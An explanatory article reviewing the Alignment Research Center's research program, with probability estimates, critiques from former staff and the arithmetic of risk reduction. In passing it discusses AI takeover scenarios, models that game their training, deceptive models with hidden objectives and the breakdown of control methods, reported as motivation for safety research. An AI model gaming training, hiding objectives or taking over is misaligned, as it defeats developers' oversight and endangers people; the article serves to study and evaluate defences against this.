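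In *ARC progress update* (2025), Neyman wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen since he first interned at ARC in 2022, and he credited the new goal of outperforming random sampling. Publications followed, but some of the speed came from choosing an easier problem. A researcher who had worked on the MLP algorithms commented under the post that trained networks lack the Gaussian behavior of random ones. They wanted ARC to address this obstacle as soon as possible to find out whether the approach could overcome it.

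Faster progress hasn't made ARC noticeably more confident. In early 2025, Matolcsi had the impression that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success. In August 2026, Christiano put the chance at about 10%, although he may have had a harder goal or a shorter deadline in mind.

### Christiano's case for a backup plan

Christiano gave that figure when he explained why he was returning to ARC despite the more urgent work in AI safety. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

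He thinks most current research tries to influence how models generalize, block harmful actions, or detect misalignment, and that all of it could fail at about the same time. Training might produce models that game it however developers adjust the details, and people might not recognize a malicious action even when someone points it out. Detecting a problem also doesn't show developers how to fix it. Slowing AI development would probably give them months or years more, but much of that time would go to handling emergencies. He therefore wants someone to work on a fundamentally different method now.

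A commenter thought Christiano was too optimistic about existing methods. The commenter argued that current models already act against their developers' intentions, and that most practical alignment work consists of more reinforcement learning, which the commenter saw little reason to trust with superhuman AI. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is worth more than Christiano claims. Christiano replied that he counts adjusting the training environments as an existing method, and that he thinks it is more likely to work than the commenter does.

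Christiano also finds it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, better work on ordinary methods would help more than a new theory. He conceded that this is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC.

The case for ARC itself depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. He says that when a simulation or numerical experiment has surprised mathematicians or physicists, they have eventually understood it in essentially every case. Language models are the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing its weights. Christiano thinks the model differs from earlier examples only in being more complex.

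The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because mathematicians choose problems they have some hope of understanding. Matolcsi offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that it is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on.

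The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, so Christiano hopes it could also find their explanations. He gives this less than even odds.

### How the numbers combine

The 10% is the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC would need to find explanations automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real data, and use it to answer questions that researchers can't answer by sampling.

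Suppose "very likely" means 90% and "less than 50-50" means 40%. There is then a 36% chance that both bets are right. If the overall figure is 10%, ARC has about a 28% chance of reaching its goals when both bets are right. On these assumptions, Christiano has more doubt about whether ARC can do the remaining work in time than about either bet.

He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent" in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. A 10% chance of success would lower the risk from 20% to 18% if success removed the risk entirely and nobody else could achieve it. His estimate is a fifth of that reduction because success would leave some risk and other people might eventually succeed without ARC's current work.

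Christiano's figure would follow, for example, if success halved the risk, removing 10 percentage points, and ARC's work in the next few years raised the chance of success from 6% to 10%. That 4-point increase would lower the expected risk by 0.4 points. Christiano also includes some smaller benefits, so his actual assumptions could be slightly less favorable. These numbers are all judgments, and their consistency with one another doesn't make any of them more likely to be right.

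Multiplying them also assumes that ARC is equally likely to succeed in safe and dangerous futures. It is probably more likely to succeed in safe ones, because slow AI progress would give ARC more time for its research and everyone else more time to avoid a disaster. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, the risk is 30% and ARC's chance of success is 5%. If progress is slow, the risk is 10% and ARC's chance is 15%. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but if success would halve the risk, ARC's work reduces it by an average of 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.

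Even a reduction of 0.4 points would be a lot for an organization with five full-time researchers. Christiano argues that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall substantially. Critics therefore have to argue that a 10% chance of success is far too high an estimate, because a 90% chance of failure is not an objection by itself.

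### One formal language for every network

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024, criticized the program's foundations in a comment on its October 2024 overview. A diagram in the overview put heuristic explanations at the root, with all of ARC's other goals depending on them. Vaintrob thought heuristic arguments were useful, but that no results justified putting them at the root. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple grid-based programs like the Game of Life. Cellular automata could be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the basis of physics.

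Vaintrob expected trained networks to have special features, such as approximate symmetries, that researchers would discover by studying the networks. A theory built mainly on assumptions of independence might not describe those features well. He asked what assumption would capture the random texture of a cat's fur inside an image model, and ARC had no proposal.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He felt comfortable defending the broadest claim, that explanations should be primarily mathematical and not stories people tell about a network. He thought ARC had focused too much on its most specific formal proposals. But he also said that conventional interpretability had produced very little that outperformed simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that by this standard Darwin would have deserved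 no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

In *steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), Vaintrob withdrew part of his criticism. He had thought that ARC was forcing together two unrelated subjects, logic and statistics, but a conversation with Scott Aaronson showed him how the no-coincidence principle connects them. A circuit might always output 0 because it checks cases of a theorem, or output mostly 1s because its last layer has more OR gates than AND gates. A complete account of surprising circuits would need both logical and statistical explanations. He still expected a fully general theory to run into the limits of logic and cryptography, and wanted ARC to study particular systems instead.

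ARC has since moved in that direction. Its best algorithm is for one architecture with random weights, and according to its 2026 overview, researchers there still learn important lessons from every new architecture. The research is productive, but they would also keep learning such lessons if there were no universal theory to find.

### Matolcsi's verdict

Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that he had become very skeptical that the program could work. He put the chance of the full plan succeeding at about 0%. He admitted that this may sound overconfident, but explained that with so much at stake, he would have kept working at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. The figure therefore partly reflects his career decision and is not a precise estimate.

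His main complaint is that ARC is far from having what its plan needs. He compared the program to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another building the road in New York. The first team represents the research on tiny networks, and the second represents the discussion of how to use explanations that nobody knows how to write. Most of his objections, including those about rare outputs and anomaly detection, don't claim to prove that the plan is impossible.

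He also says he never managed to describe the agenda in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu, so some of his objections may not apply to it. But he discussed these problems with them for more than a year, so he would probably have heard a simple and convincing answer if there were one.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's answers were now bolder and easier to prove wrong, which was good for "either succeeding or failing faster". For instance, if ARC fails to explain a purely computational system, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling some behavior a brute fact. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage, so his verdict applies to the 2025 plan, and he hasn't said whether the new plan changes his mind.

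### Is there enough time?

Even if ARC's plan is sound, it could arrive too late, because some parts of it won't be testable for years. Christiano puts the risk of losing control within three years at 15%. If he means roughly the same event as the takeover in his August estimate, most of the danger comes soon.

Part of ARC's response is to automate its own research. Its researchers already use language models extensively, and in August it advertised for an "automation lead" to build better tools and get access to models and computing power. One entrant in the White-Box Estimation Challenge reported that language models had done almost all the research, including generating ideas and running experiments, and published a list of 69 ideas that hadn't worked.

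The contest suits automation because software can measure an algorithm's error and computation without human judgment. There is no similar measure for deciding what counts as mechanistic or what form advice should take. Christiano expects that conceptual work by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good only in the short term. Automation is therefore likely to help most with the contest, which is already the fastest-moving part of the research program.

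Winer suggests that ARC could also share the work by asking academics to develop estimators for the systems they know best, such as transformers or models from condensed matter physics. He doesn't think ARC can yet share the problem of real-world inputs this way, because it takes too much background knowledge. He thinks the problem has at least become a series of definite technical questions.

### A less ambitious goal

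In a 2025 reply to Matolcsi, Hilton said that, for him, the best reason to pursue the program was that it might produce a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a framework to be useful for something even if ARC had to change its current ideas for applying it, just as a complete reverse-engineering of a network would be.

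Matolcsi asked for a useful application that would avoid the problem of facts learned from real data. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that there was no realistic one. The only candidate was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, which he didn't find compelling, partly because the model would still have learned from real data. He still thought it would be easier to develop the framework first, but accepted that ARC should work on both problems in parallel to some extent. Hilton's goal is less demanding than aligning a superhuman AI, but it shares one of the full plan's hardest problems.

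Christiano had made a similar case for partial success in 2022. He wrote that a decisive solution to alignment accounted for less than half of ARC's expected impact. If nobody could find explanations for arbitrary models, ARC might still produce algorithms that often work in practice, or a precise goal for judging interpretability research.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, by a writer on a research fellowship, welcomes the sampling target as a clear goal in a field whose goals have usually been vague. A clear target also lets ARC pay outsiders to work on the problem, and ARC promised at least $100,000 in contest prizes.

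### Views from outside

Few people outside ARC have evaluated the whole program in detail. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, ARC's work has a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. An annual review of technical AI safety published in 2025 covers the field in about 800 links, but each entry received only about two hours of work, too little to judge whether the mathematics will work. Vaintrob and Matolcsi remain the most detailed critics, and both worked at ARC.

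*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, covers some of ARC's concerns. It warns that safety arguments based on average behavior give little assurance if an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states. It also asks whether researchers could reconstruct a model's hidden objectives from its training history, and how much developers would need to record. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on this question, although ARC's plan to record structure during training addresses a closely related problem.

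On deceptive models, however, the agenda says that frontier models are too hard to interpret and that the most practical option is to understand and steer the biases that determine how they generalize. This is one of the approaches Christiano fears could break down. The disagreement is partly about whether it is more tractable to control what training produces or to explain it afterward. Nobody has done either for a frontier model.

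### Winer's test

Winer described continued failure to find toy examples in which a description of a network's structure corrects a bad estimate as a "huge red flag". This would show up long before any failure on a frontier model.

Christiano sets no deadline, but the period he gives for discovering a failure ends in August 2027. Before then, ARC could look for a small structured network on which its existing estimator fails, and show that a compact description of the structure makes the estimate at least as accurate as sampling with the same compute. The method would also have to scale at least as well as training does, since Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't. ARC's explanation of the ten-parameter AlgZoo network wouldn't meet this requirement, because the work it takes grows exponentially with sequence length.
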